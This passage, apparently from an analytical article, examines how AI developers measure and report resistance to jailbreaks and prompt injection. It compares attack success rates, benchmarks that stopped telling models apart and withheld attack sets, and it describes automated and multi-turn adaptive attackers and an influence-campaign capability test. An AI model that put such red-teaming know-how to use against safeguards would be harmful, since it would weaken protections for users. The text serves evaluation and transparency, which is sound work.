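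The same card shows why a baseline should be rerun when a test changes. In July, Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests in a coding test with 61 malicious prompts. On the updated test in September, it scored 83.6%, and the new model, Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with different safeguards), scored 90.3%. Mythos 5.1's gain over Opus 5 is 6.7 points with the new baseline, but would have been 1.3 points with the old one.

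OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail on jailbreaks. It reports 95% confidence intervals for a static set of attacks, and half the attacks in each test came from a model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In a second evaluation, attackers unlike those used in training probed the model over several turns and adjusted to its answers. OpenAI plots these results against the number of attempts. It ran both evaluations without its production safeguards and notes that it designed the static set to beat older models.

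For prompt injection, OpenAI relies mainly on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a relative reduction of 94%. On a version of Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a reduction of 69%. The larger number of attempts explains little of the gap between the two reductions, because converting to single-attempt rates with the formula for equally hard goals raises the 69% only to about 72%. One would expect a smaller gain on outside attacks if Astra had partly learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

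The two tests rank OpenAI's own models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August results for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna look the most robust. In Anthropic's July results on the IPI benchmark, the rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI updated the models between the tests, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal.

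Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, although both come from Gray Swan. OpenAI's figure is based on 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Anthropic's on 1,130 from one. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 27.0% in OpenAI's comparison and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's version was probably harder. Opus 5 may still be more robust than Astra, but measuring the difference would require testing both on the same attacks.

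Google has disclosed less. In a comparison of developers' documents from around June 2026, VentureBeat found a model card and a separate safety report for the Gemini 3 series, but no published results on prompt injection, so readers interested in Gemini have to rely on outside tests such as Gray Swan's. It also found that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 had a single score, for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

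### Replacing saturated tests

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped tests because their models had become too good at them.

| Developer | Old test | Why it was no longer useful | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark | Claude models at or near the best possible score for several releases | IPI benchmark |
| Anthropic | Earlier computer-use attacker | 0% success against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking | Stronger attacker from Gray Swan |
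| OpenAI | "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" | Saturated by recent models | Automated attacks by GPT-Red |

A benchmark can quickly stop distinguishing between models. In November 2025, attackers beat Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By the following summer, Anthropic had retired ART, Gray Swan's older benchmark, because it no longer separated successive Claude models.

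The replacements are already becoming less useful for the most robust models. OpenAI describes Astra's score of 99.99% on direct injections as saturated. The IPI benchmark still separates developers well, with attack success rates within 15 attempts ranging from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But a successor to Opus 5 could improve on its 2.0% by at most 2 percentage points.

In February Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and 4.6 against both its old computer-use attacker and a new, stronger one, so that its old and new results could be compared. Without extended thinking, the old attacker's success rate within 200 attempts fell from 28.6% for Opus 4.5 to 7.14% for Opus 4.6. The new attacker's was 85.7% for both. A reader who saw only the old test would have credited Opus 4.6 with a large improvement, which disappears within 200 attempts by the new attacker. On a single attempt, the new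 attacker still succeeded less often against Opus 4.6 (20.0%) than against Opus 4.5 (35.4%).

A saturated test should count as inconclusive. Anthropic applied this rule to a test of whether Mythos 5.1, with its safety training reduced, could run a political influence campaign. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, close to the maximum. Anthropic concluded that the test could no longer show whether the model had crossed its threshold for dangerous manipulation, partly because the targets were simulated people.

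### When the developer withholds the attacks

Developers seldom publish the attacks behind their figures. The Opus 5 card gives no specific reason for this, but it includes general limits on disclosure. When Anthropic asked another Claude model to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records, it explained in the instructions that it did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information or draw undue attention to ways of misusing its models. Both concerns would apply to a list of working attacks. A developer may also want to keep the attacks out of other models' training data.

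These are good reasons to withhold the text of an attack, but not to withhold the number of successes, the results for each scenario or the judge's error rates. A developer can number the scenarios and publish a table showing which ones each model failed.

Outside evaluators can also attack the model themselves. Their attacks will differ from the developer's, so a different success rate doesn't prove that the developer was wrong. But if competent outsiders easily break a model for which the developer reported a 0% attack success rate, the developer's attacks were probably too weak. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. If developers gave such groups the withheld attacks in confidence, the groups could also rerun a random sample, read the responses and estimate the judge's errors without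 publishing anything dangerous.

Two easier measures would help readers who have no such access. First, a developer could run its private attacks on a well-known open model and publish the success rate. Anyone could then try public attacks on the same model, under the same rules, and see whether the private ones are stronger. Second, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the attack files before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. An evaluator who later sees the files can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer did not replace inconvenient attacks after seeing the results.
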